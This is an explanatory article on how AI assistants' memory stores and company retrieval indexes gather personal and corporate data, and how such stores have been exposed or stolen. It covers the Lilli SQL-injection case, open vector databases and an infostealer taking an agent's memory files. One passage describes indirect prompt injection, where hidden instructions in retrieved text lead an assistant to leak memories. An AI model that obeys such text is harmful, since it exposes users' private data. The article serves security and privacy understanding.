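# Assistant memory and retrieval indexes as targets for data theft

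## How assistants store information and find it again

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply by continuing the text it is given. That text, called the context, contains the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and anything else the operator's software adds. The model keeps no record of a conversation once it ends. For an assistant to use information about a user a week later, ordinary software must fetch it from a separate store and add it to the context.

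Assistants mainly use two kinds of store. A memory store keeps information about a user between conversations, in the form of saved facts, written summaries and searchable chat history. A retrieval index is a searchable copy of documents, cut into pieces, from which an assistant fetches text to answer a question. People who use an assistant at home mostly encounter the memory store. Employees encounter the retrieval index when their company lets an assistant draw on its mail, messages and files. Both stores put information that used to be in many separate places behind a single search function, which makes it easier for both users and thieves to find.

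### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

Memory takes three common forms: a list of saved facts, a profile that software writes in the background, and search over past chats. ChatGPT's memory began with the list in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system. A user could write "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the software added a line to the list for use in later chats. It added lines only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, so it missed much of what users mentioned in passing. The lines also became outdated, so ChatGPT might still treat the user as being in Singapore after the trip was over.

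In April 2025 OpenAI added the background profile. A process the company calls dreaming writes a description of the user from their past chats, without waiting for a request to remember anything. At first it only supplemented the saved list. The 2026 version can provide memory on its own, and it revises entries over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users to about a fifth of the earlier amount, which let it start extending the new system beyond paying subscribers.

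Search over past chats instead leaves the old conversations as they were, and the assistant looks up passages when a question calls for them. Claude offers this to paying users. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the feature uses retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches stored text and gives it to a model before the model answers. The search appears as a step in the conversation.

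The products now mix these forms. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. Users can read and correct a memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use, so users can't rely on it to see everything that is stored. Users can switch back to the old itemised list where that option exists.

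Claude has moved in roughly the opposite direction, from a single summary to separate items. Anthropic used to produce one synthesis of a user's chats every 24 hours, and still describes that design for Enterprise customers who have the older version. In the newer version, Claude saves information during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files, arranged by topic, that the user can open, edit or delete. Claude Cowork, a product for handing over whole tasks, uses the same files when those tasks run in the cloud. The files exclude health, religion and similar subjects unless the user opts in.

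Gemini stores instructions that the user asks it to save, and its Memory setting lets it generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls personalised insights from past chats. The setting was on by default when Google brought it to Britain in April 2026, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google added an editable summary in November. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, describes categories for the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and a history of changes. Google officially limits the summary to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country.

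### Building an index over an organisation's documents

A company's retrieval index starts from connectors, programs that sign in to the mail system, the chat service and the file servers and copy what they find. They return at intervals to pick up new and altered documents. (Some products make no copy, and query the mail or file system afresh for each question. They still bring the text they find into the model's context.)

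Other software then cuts each document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. A forty-page contract is too long and varied to match against one question, but a chunk holding the termination clause will match a question about termination. A model called an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The software saves the embeddings in a vector database, which can find those closest to a query. When an employee asks a question, the same encoder turns it into an embedding, the database returns the chunks with the nearest embeddings, and the assistant's software puts those chunks into the context with the question.

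"Nearest" usually means highest cosine similarity. Each embedding is an arrow from the origin, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how far they point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

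cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Real encoders produce hundreds or thousands of numbers for each text, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that an encoder gave these embeddings to a user's question and two stored sentences:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| "When is my work trip?" | (3, 4) | |
| "The user flies to Singapore in July." | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
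| "The user likes vegetarian recipes." | (4, −3) | 0 |

Every arrow here has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. For the sentence about Singapore, the sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. For the sentence about recipes, the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the similarity is 0. The database therefore returns the Singapore sentence, even though it shares no words with the question. Doubling an embedding from (4, 3) to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Many systems combine this comparison with ordinary keyword matching, which works better for things like invoice numbers and surnames.

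The assistant uses embeddings only for search, because the language model needs the text itself. Most vector databases therefore store each chunk's text in the same record as its embedding, often with the file name and other labels. Someone who copies such a database gets readable documents and often has no need for embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding. Inversion matters when the operator has stored the text elsewhere or encrypted it but left the embeddings unprotected.

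### One fact, from writing to use

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a stored memory into six phases. Four of them trace the path from a remark to its effect on a later answer: write, store, retrieve and use ("execute" in the survey). The other two are sharing between systems and deletion. The July trip to Singapore can illustrate the first four. Suppose the traveller has mentioned it to a personal assistant, and the employer's travel desk has confirmed it in an email that a connector copies into the company's index.

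A user can ask an assistant to save a fact to memory, but the software mostly saves facts without being asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined ChatGPT histories collected in February 2026 from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For each entry ChatGPT had saved, they searched the user's preceding message for commands such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for misspellings. More than 95% of entries followed a message with no such command. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because a request worded differently from the commands on their list would count as automatic. The data also predate the 2026 version of dreaming, which depends even less on requests.

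People other than the user can also add text to what an assistant stores. Lin and colleagues list web pages the assistant visits as a possible source of memories, because the software may store what it finds there. Even more people can add to the company's index, because a connector copies whatever is in the mailbox or shared folder. Anyone who can email an indexed address or edit an indexed file can put text into the index without direct access to the database.

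**Store.** The fact now sits on the operator's servers, as a line in a list, a phrase in a profile or a chunk with its embedding. Its meaning may have changed when it was saved. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, so "I might go to Singapore" could become a settled plan. Anyone signed in to the account can read and correct the entry in the settings. Reading it can be as easy as asking the assistant, and Google suggests asking Gemini "What do you know about me?"

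The operator's systems must also be able to read the entry to search it. Anthropic encrypts stored memories on its servers, which protects against disk theft but leaves the text readable to any software with the key. Anthropic says Claude cannot search past chats when a business customer manages its own encryption keys.

Employers also have access. On Claude's business plans, an organisation's owners cannot open an employee's individual memories, but administrators can run data exports that include them. The audit log records when an owner switches memory on or off but does not record edits by individual members, so it would not show that someone had altered the Singapore entry from inside the employee's account. In the company's index, the administrators of the vector database can normally read and change every record, and so can any program that has the database password. The permissions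 on the original email carry over only if the index's builders copied them and check them at each search.

**Retrieve.** Some months later the traveller asks what to pack. The software may insert a ready-made profile into the conversation, as Claude's older daily synthesis does in every new chat outside a project, or it may run a search and pick the closest entries. The user seldom chooses what comes back. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context when that is likely to improve the answer and does not search the user's history every time. Each search runs with access rights that determine whose text it can reach. Settings can narrow the search to one project, and a company's index should skip documents that the employee could not have opened directly. Within those limits, the search returns the highest-ranked entries, so anyone who managed to write an entry that scores well against likely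 questions can influence what the model receives.

The sentence about Singapore is now part of the model's context, beside the question about packing, and the model can repeat or paraphrase it in anything it writes next. Usually only the traveller sees the answer, which suggests light clothes. If the user shares the conversation through a link, OpenAI leaves out the list of memory sources that appears below a reply, but the reply itself may still mention the trip. ChatGPT can also put remembered details such as a location or a diet into its web searches, which sends part of the memory outside the conversation in a query the user did not type. An assistant that can send email, fill in forms or call other programs has more ways to pass on what is in its context.

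At this stage, an attacker can read the fact without access to the database by influencing what the model writes or where it sends its output. Text that could do this reaches the model by the same route as the memory. In indirect prompt injection, an assistant reads and follows instructions hidden in a web page, email or document. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved text in one context and cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should obey from text it should treat only as information.

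## Why gathered data is worth more to a thief

The July trip to Singapore appeared in the traveller's chats and in the travel desk's email before any assistant stored it. Whether the gathered version in a memory store or company index is worth more to a thief than those originals depends on three effects. Copying gives a thief one more place to steal the same fact. Linking puts facts about one person or project side by side, so a reader can draw conclusions that no single item supports. Condensing turns long conversations into a few short statements that take seconds to read. The evidence for linking is good. Condensing matters less than some published figures suggest, and copying matters far more for a company's index than for a personal memory.

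### One more place to steal from

The travel desk's email may already exist in the traveller's mailbox, the desk's sent folder and the company's mail archive. A connector that copies it into the retrieval index adds another location, with its own password, administrators and perhaps outside supplier. A thief needs access to only one of these locations and can choose the one with the weakest defences. Copying the email doesn't change its value, but it raises the chance of theft. The copy may also stay in the index after the traveller deletes the original.

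Gathering data into a personal assistant's memory makes it only slightly more valuable to a thief, because the memories and the chats they came from are usually behind the same login. Someone with a stolen password can read both. The memories are more exposed than the old chats in one way, though, because the software keeps putting them into new conversations, where they can leak.

A thief who steals one employee's mail password gets one mailbox, but a company's index may hold text from hundreds of mailboxes and shared folders in a single database. A thief who gets that database's password can read the text without breaking into any of the mailboxes or folders.

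### How harmless facts become revealing together

*The Digital Person* (Solove, 2004), a law professor's book on commercial and government databases, calls the linking of personal information the aggregation effect. Solove argued that most information about people is not secret but scattered among acquaintances, shops, offices and computer files, and few people would mind a stranger learning any one piece of it. Someone who combines the pieces can infer things that the person never told anybody. Some pieces also lead to others. A US Social Security number, for example, reveals little about its owner but gives access to financial, school and medical records.

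Suppose the traveller's assistant has saved four facts over a year: the dates of the Singapore trip, a home address for parcels, that the traveller lives alone, and that they collect vintage cameras. The airline knows the dates, the courier knows the address, and friends know the rest. None of them learned anything worth hiding, but a burglar with all four facts would know which house will be empty, when, and what is inside.

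Gathered data can also reveal a company's projects. A hotel booking near a competitor's headquarters, a request for a valuation and a week blocked out in the finance director's calendar would each mean little to an outsider, but together they suggest an unannounced takeover, and someone could trade shares on that information. These records might sit in three departments' files, but if an index covers all three, one search could find them all.

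The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989, in a case about rap sheets, the FBI's summaries of people's arrests and convictions. Journalists had asked for the sheets on several brothers, and the FBI released all but that of Charles Medico, the only one still living. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a party to the case, describes the Court's reasoning as one of practical obscurity, meaning that the records were available elsewhere but only to someone willing to hunt for them. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) quotes the Court's contrast between a search of courthouses and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse". In 2018 the Court applied similar reasoning to long-term records of a person's movements, which reveal family, political and religious ties even though passers-by can see any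 one trip.

Solove notes that most American courts still treat information as unprotected once a person has exposed it to others. Privacy scholars María Angel and Ryan Calo argue that Solove's wider theory gives no clear test of what counts as a privacy problem. A thief gains from linked facts however these disputes over what the law should protect are settled.

Solove pointed out in 2004 that files assembled from fragments are often wrong. A Maryland woman who had been wrongly arrested for burglary lost her job as a substitute teacher until she could prove the mistake, because official databases still listed the arrest. Errors like this hurt the person described, but they also make the file less reliable for whoever steals it.

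Linked records can reveal things that people took care not to state. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. Participants mostly described what they needed and kept diagnoses for medical questions. They might ask for places a wheelchair user can reach without naming a condition. One such request could be for a friend, but a year of them in a memory store leaves little doubt that the user is disabled. Participants valued not having to repeat themselves, but they also found disability information turning up in conversations where it did not belong. The lead author is disabled, and an assistant inserted a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Twelve interviews are too few to show how often this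 happens.

### Testing whether software joins the facts

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, measured linking directly with a benchmark called MemJoin. In one example, the user asks the assistant to note the date of an appointment, and in a later session mentions the code used to book it. In another session, the user comes across a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the three sessions show that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. The user later asks for a packing list for the next appointment, which does not require mentioning counselling.

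MemJoin contains 288 invented cases in which a user's secret can be recovered only by combining several sessions. Each secret ties the user to a sensitive service or attribute, a place and a date. Yang and colleagues had three AI models check every case. At least two had to recover the secret from the full history. All three had to agree that no single session revealed it, and that it could no longer be recovered when the researchers broke one of the cross-references between sessions.

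The researchers then ran the sessions through six memory systems. Each system selected what to store and retrieved up to five items for the later task, and a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the reply. The model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. The researchers ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two replies stated the service, the place and the date and connected them to the user. The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with retrieved memories, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% with the full history and none with no history.

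Another experiment removed the links between facts by replacing names and identifiers that recurred across records with labels unique to each statement, so that nothing showed that two records concerned the same person. It compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were all visible before and after the change. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system, MemGPT, from 16.4% to 7.7% with another, A-Mem, and from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model received the original sessions as separate items. The model's input contained the same sensitive values each time, so the drop came from losing the links.

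These rates probably understate what a thief could learn from the same records. The model was writing packing lists and similar everyday texts and had been told to be discreet, whereas a thief could read the whole store and look for secrets. When the researchers gave the model everything a system had stored instead of the five best matches, disclosure rose for all six systems. The rates don't measure how many real people have such secrets spread across their chats, because the researchers built every case to contain one. Other AI models graded the replies, and people did not systematically check the grades.

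MemJoin also provides some evidence against this view. The full history revealed more than the memories retrieved by any system, partly because the software had dropped some of the clues. LangMem, for example, kept all three values in only about 60% of runs. But memory sometimes exposed secrets that the full history had not, including 15 of the 40 that A-Mem disclosed. Some of these 15 may reflect chance differences between runs, but a connection is plausibly easier to notice in organised notes than in a long transcript.

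### What two audits found in ChatGPT's memory

MemJoin's users are invented. The best evidence about real users comes from people who downloaded their ChatGPT data and gave it to researchers. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 regular users through the survey platform Prolific, most of them in the United States and western Europe. The participants obtained their histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Sixty-five of the histories contained saved memories, for a total of 2,050.

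The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found one in only 84 cases. The other 96% of entries did not follow a detectable request. Zaman and Hoque found almost the same percentage with a similar search.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries by the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% of entries as containing personal data, most often names and details of economic or social identity, and 7% as containing data in the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, such as health and religion. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand to check this. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough figure. It also counts personal data narrowly, since the GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, and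 a saved memory normally belongs to an identifiable account holder.

GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries, and here it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. About three quarters of these entries recorded what the user wanted or preferred, and only 14% (about 7% of all entries) recorded an emotion. Some are still intimate, like the one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Wants and plans are also useful to a criminal, because a fraudulent message works better when it offers something the victim is looking for.

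Zaman and Hoque studied health information in 179,057 conversations and 7,051 memory entries. They labeled the data with Llama 3.3, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers, which kept the data from outside companies. The model classified each conversation or entry by its most sensitive kind of health information and scored its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). It was 94% accurate in a manual check of 200 cases. The table compares the two sets. Some of its percentages are calculated from counts that Zaman and Hoque published.

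| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing health information | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Scored above "no risk" | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Scored as high or extreme risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Mainly about symptoms or physical state | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Mainly a direct identifier, such as a patient number | 0.35% | 0.96% |

In the top row, memory appears twice as rich in health information as the chats behind it, but the doubling seems to come mostly from how the model labelled ordinary facts about a person. Of the 2,899 entries with a health label, 62% mainly recorded age, gender or occupation. At least 1,608 of them also received the lowest risk score, which the scoring rules reserve for text with no personal health data. By risk score, memories held slightly less health information than chats.

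Direct identifiers were the exception. Their share in the memories was nearly three times their share in the chats, although only 68 entries contained them. The true numbers are probably higher for both, because the researchers' software removed names, places and phone numbers before the analysis.

Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. Someone asks about a cough, and the store then describes a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough", with nothing to show that the cough ended months ago. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of examples, and they did not measure how often it happens. Readers cannot compare the examples with what users wrote, because a model had replaced the identifying details and the original messages are not printed. The table gives some reason to think that it is uncommon, since symptoms made up a smaller share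 of memories than of chats.

Dash and colleagues partly measured the same tendency. They had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings occurred because GPT-4o could not see files that the user had uploaded. Others reflected unjustified inferences, such as the entry "User likes Nirvana" for a user who had asked for bands like Nirvana. A thief who bought such a store would get mostly accurate statements mixed with some unlabeled guesses.

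The health audit shows more clearly how details within a single entry can be linked. One anonymised example, a record with the highest risk score, describes a 52-year-old who runs a family farm in rural Saskatchewan and attends a rehabilitation programme for severe depression. The record contains no name, but a neighbour could probably identify the person from these details.

Both audits cover people who were willing and able to export their data, and both examined only ChatGPT's older list of saved facts. The background profile, now the default, draws on many conversations at once, so it probably links more information than the list did.

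### When the thief could take the originals

Much of this material already sits in chat logs and mailboxes, which hold more than any summary of them. Zaman and Hoque found that users with saved memories had about nine entries each on average, while the median user in the sample had typed 427 messages. Most of what those messages contained never reached memory, so a thief who could take either would do better with the log.

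Condensed data saves a thief reading time, but a thief who has stolen a full chat log can now condense it quickly. Dash and colleagues had three openly available models imitate the way ChatGPT writes memories. The models took 0.13 to 0.39 seconds per message, and the researchers judged most of the results they checked to be very similar to the real entries. At that speed, 427 messages take between one and three minutes. The thief can therefore produce the summary that the operator's software would have made, and can tailor it to passwords, illnesses or bank details instead of whatever helps an assistant.

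A memory's short form matters more when the thief has little time or can extract only a little data. Nine sentences of memory fit in a photograph of an unlocked screen, or in one reply or web request from an assistant that an attacker has misled, but hundreds of messages do not. In those situations, the memory is the easiest part of the account to take.

When an assistant draws on several services, how much a thief gains from the combined data depends on the access the thief already has. Joshi and Bogen, in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier*, describe Google's Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use a person's Gmail, photos, search history and YouTube history. All of these already belong to one Google account, so a thief with the password gains only the convenience of having Gemini search them together. An attacker who can influence Gemini's replies but cannot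 sign in gains much more, because the feature gives Gemini access to the mail and photos.

A company's original documents are a weaker substitute for its index. To collect them, a thief would have to break into many accounts and file servers, each with its own permissions and its own chance of raising an alarm, and then work out which documents belong together. The index's builders have already done both. Stealing an employee's password may still be the easier way to get that one person's correspondence, but a thief who wants to know what the company is planning would look for the index.

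## How whole stores have been copied or left open

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how, in February 2026, the security company's software reached the data and index behind Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. The software queried the database directly instead of tricking Lilli into revealing anything. Other owners have left their stores open to anyone who found the address.

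Headlines about such cases usually give the amount of data an intruder could have read. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), a commentary by a writer who took no part in the test, distinguishes this from the amount the intruder actually read and the amount the intruder copied and kept. Most of the disagreement about Lilli, the McKinsey platform, is about the differences between these amounts.

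### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. By CodeWall's figures, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees used it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month about strategy, finances, mergers and client work. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the firm had turned "all of the firm's knowledge" into embeddings. Lilli searched by meaning and by keyword, another model reordered the results, and the answer cited the original documents. A consultant could draw on decades of research with one question, but anyone who got past the system's defences could also reach the text of that research.

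Those defences had ordinary holes. According to CodeWall, 22 of the more than 200 entry points that Lilli offered to other software accepted requests without a login. One of the 22 also had an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider pass commands to a database through what should be plain input. Elsewhere the software handed over an individual employee's records without checking who was asking. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told readers much the same in a comment that The Stack quoted: "Classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system." (AppSec is short for application security.)

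CodeWall says its AI agent, which looks for flaws and follows them up without a person directing it, was able to read and change the whole live database within two hours. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that this took $20 worth of model usage, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the problem for more than two years. If Price is right, both defenders and thieves will be able to cheaply find flaws that used to survive because nobody looked hard enough.

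CodeWall reported that the following data was within reach:

| Data | Number | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Staff conversations, stored as readable text |
| Document chunks | 3.68 million | The knowledge base behind Lilli's answers, with file locations |
| Files | 728,000 | Names and, CodeWall says, download links |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Everyone on the platform |
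| Assistants and workspaces | 384,000 and 94,000 | The ways in which staff had set up Lilli for their work |
| Vector stores at OpenAI | Over 266,000 | Indexes that an outside supplier held |

The message total works out to about 800 per account, which is high but believable. At 500,000 prompts a month, thirty months of use would produce 15 million prompts, or 30 million messages counting replies, and the database may also have held other kinds of message. If each chunk holds about 300 words, or roughly 2 kilobytes, all 3.68 million would take up about 7 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a phone.

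It is less clear how much of this the agent opened. CodeWall says the agent retrieved live records, including an employee's identifier and individual employees' search histories, and that it read only what it needed to confirm each flaw and its extent. CodeWall published no sample records or other proof of the totals. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* accepts the flaw as credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it, but points out that the figures may be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. Row counts seem much more likely, because flaws of this type usually let data out slowly, and pulling 46.5 million messages through one would probably take far longer than two hours.

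The evidence is weakest for the files. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall says the database also gave direct download links. Both can be true if the links worked only with further permission. CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent stopped trying to open files once it had found the problems, so its account does not establish whether the files were accessible.

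The assurance to the Financial Times covered only files. Even if those were safe, the text of many documents may have been exposed, because the index held its own copy. CodeWall says the chunks were Lilli's entire knowledge base, in a database that anyone could read.

In a statement of 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention the chunks or the internal messages. But consultants used Lilli to discuss client work, so anyone who read the messages in bulk would almost certainly have read client information, and the finding is therefore evidence that nobody did. The strength of that evidence depends on how complete McKinsey's records were. Lilli had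 been running for more than two years, and McKinsey issued the statement only eleven days after CodeWall's discovery. The commentary describes even the nine days before CodeWall published as a short time in which to rule out earlier intruders.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the story. Price is CodeWall's only employee, according to the Financial Times, and the company's post ends with an invitation to potential customers. McKinsey earns a large part of its revenue from advising companies on AI. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before publication, which would suggest that the firm found the figures acceptable, though Price is the only source for this. Later summaries have left out most of the doubts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, lists 728,000 "confidential files" among the things the agent gained access to.

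### Chat services with open storage

The Lilli intruder needed some skill, but anyone could open 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai, a service that sells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models through one platform. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found the files in a public Microsoft Azure storage container. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain.

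About 22 of the 22.72 terabytes in the headline are pictures, video and sound. The most revealing material took up little space. More than 144,000 chat logs, under 1% of the files, held users' prompts and the replies, with times and costs. Some contained dates of birth and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves. Another 26,000 or so compressed archives held summaries of conversations and the files that users had attached to them. The data also included documents that people seem to have uploaded for private analysis, and logs from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

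The data went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded any of it, but this is limited reassurance because normally only the container's owner and the cloud provider can see who has accessed it.

Criminals look for unprotected databases and often find them. ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) reports that the security company Flare found more than 208,500 servers on the internet running MongoDB, a widely used general-purpose database. About 3,100 of them had no protection, and attackers had already wiped nearly half of those and left ransom notes. The share that strangers had accessed must be higher, because a thief can copy a database without wiping it or leaving a note.

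Between July and November 2026, researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent roughly two million prompts to widely used AI services. They put unique web addresses and cloud-computing credentials in the prompts so that they could detect any use by a stranger. Outsiders visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to the newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos attributes this partly to break-ins at providers and partly to companies in "inference marketplaces", where a middleman passes each request to one of many firms that run the models. The newsletter doesn't give the number of secrets that strangers used, so the experiment shows that prompts leak from such services but not how often.

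404 Media reported that a researcher who goes by Harry copied data from the chat app Chat & Ask AI. The app kept its users' conversations on Google's Firebase platform with settings that let almost anyone register as an authorised user. Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and extracted about one million messages from 60,000 users for analysis. Some users had asked the app for help with suicide notes. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that the app's maker, Codeway, reportedly fixed the settings within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026. Harry then tested 200 iPhone and iPad apps for the same mistake and found it in 103.

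Bondu, which makes an AI toy that talks with children, left a web portal open to anyone with a Gmail account. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) records that researchers could open more than 50,000 logs of children's conversations before the company fixed the flaw. The portal apparently asked visitors to sign in but didn't check whether they were authorized to use it.

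In these cases, only researchers are known to have looked inside. OmniGPT, which like 302.ai offers several companies' models in one place, is an exception. CPO Magazine reported that a criminal using the name Gloomer claimed to have leaked 34 million lines of OmniGPT users' chats, 30,000 email addresses and links to every uploaded file. Sellers of stolen data have reason to exaggerate such figures.

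### Vector databases open to the internet

Most of the stores above were chat logs. Security companies have also searched the internet for vector databases that had been left open. Much of this work concerns Chroma, an open-source product that small chatbots often use.

UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma servers on the internet in April 2025. When it anonymously requested their contents, 406 returned data and the rest refused or were empty. Trend Micro's *State of AI Security Report 1H 2025* (2025) counted over 200 completely unprotected Chroma servers a month later. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* gives a newer figure of 2,500, summarising a report by TrendAI, Trend Micro's AI security business.

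| Count by | Period | What it counted | Chroma servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | April 2025 | Reachable from the internet | 1,170 |
| UpGuard | April 2025 | Returned data without a password | 406 |
| Trend Micro | May 2025 | Completely unprotected | Over 200 |
| TrendAI | September to December 2025 | Exposed to the internet | 2,500 |

The number of exposed servers appears to have doubled within a year. But TrendAI watched for four months, while UpGuard took one survey, so part of the rise could come from servers that were online only briefly. An exposed server may still require a password. If the share without one had stayed at the roughly one-third that UpGuard found, about 870 of the 2,500 would have been readable, although nobody has published that figure.

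Most of the 406 databases that UpGuard could read held experiments with little unique data, and several held details of flats and hotels in and around India that their owners meant visitors to see. Others held more sensitive data. One contained customer-support conversations that a company had loaded to improve its chatbot, and another leaked personal information about people in Canva's programme for outside designers.

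Other companies have published their worst finds without saying how many servers they examined. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes over a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining in a Qdrant vector database with no password. Orca Security, which sells tools for detecting such databases, found names with national identity numbers, patients' diagnoses and facial recognition records in several makes of database. One database indexed a company's support tickets, in which customers had written their passwords so that staff could investigate a fault. Orca's researchers used those passwords to sign in to the customers' accounts on other platforms. None of these finds required embedding inversion, because the text was stored in readable form.

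Owners often leave a store open by keeping the default settings. According to its documentation, Chroma does not require authentication unless someone turns it on. Developers first install such software on their own laptops, where a missing password does little harm, and then move the same set-up to a public server. LeakIX blames the makers, who could ship the software with authentication turned on. That has worked for Elasticsearch, an older search database. According to UpGuard, it also came without authentication until frequent leaks persuaded its maker to change the default.

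### Memory files on one user's computer

Users who distrust central storage can run an agent that keeps its memory on their own machine. One such personal agent, OpenClaw, writes its memory to plain-text files in a folder. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers (malware that collects passwords and files and sends them to a criminal), reported that one had copied an OpenClaw folder from an infected computer.

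This was a confirmed theft, unlike the Lilli and 302.ai cases. Hudson Rock published images of the stolen files, which included the agent's settings (with an access token), the private cryptographic key that identified the user's device, a file describing how the agent should behave, and the agent's memory files. Hudson Rock concealed the victim's identity, so its account can't be checked against the owner's.

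Hudson Rock writes that the memory files "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events. It infers this from the behaviour file, which told the agent to be bold about reading and organising. Someone who had only just installed OpenClaw might have had almost nothing in them. The risk from the token and key is easier to assess. Hudson Rock says the token would let a thief connect to the agent from outside if the computer accepted such connections, and the key could let the thief pose as the victim's device.

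The malware collected files by type and folder name, as such programs have done for years. It exploited no flaw in OpenClaw and had no special module to search for it. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold to criminals since 2018. Hudson Rock expects makers of such programs to add modules for AI agents, but the evidence so far fits a less deliberate pattern. Sophos (2026) saw criminals claim on underground forums that AI prompts and generated data may be taken incidentally in attacks with other aims.

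### One barrier for everyone or one for each person

The SQL injection flaw in Lilli put McKinsey's conversations and research within reach because the firm had chosen to gather them there. The same flaw in a canteen-booking page would have exposed only lunch orders. The mistakes in all these cases were ordinary: a missing login check, a public storage container, an unchanged default setting, an infected laptop. How much each one exposed depended on earlier decisions about what to collect and where to store it.

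Those decisions can concentrate data in different ways. Chat & Ask AI had about 12 messages for each of its 25 million users, while Lilli had about 800 for each of its 57,000 accounts. The app would be more useful to a thief who wanted a few embarrassing chats for blackmail, and Lilli to one who wanted to understand a business. The OpenClaw thief got one person's files, but they included keys. The support tickets that Orca found also gave access to other systems, though nobody had built that index to hold passwords.

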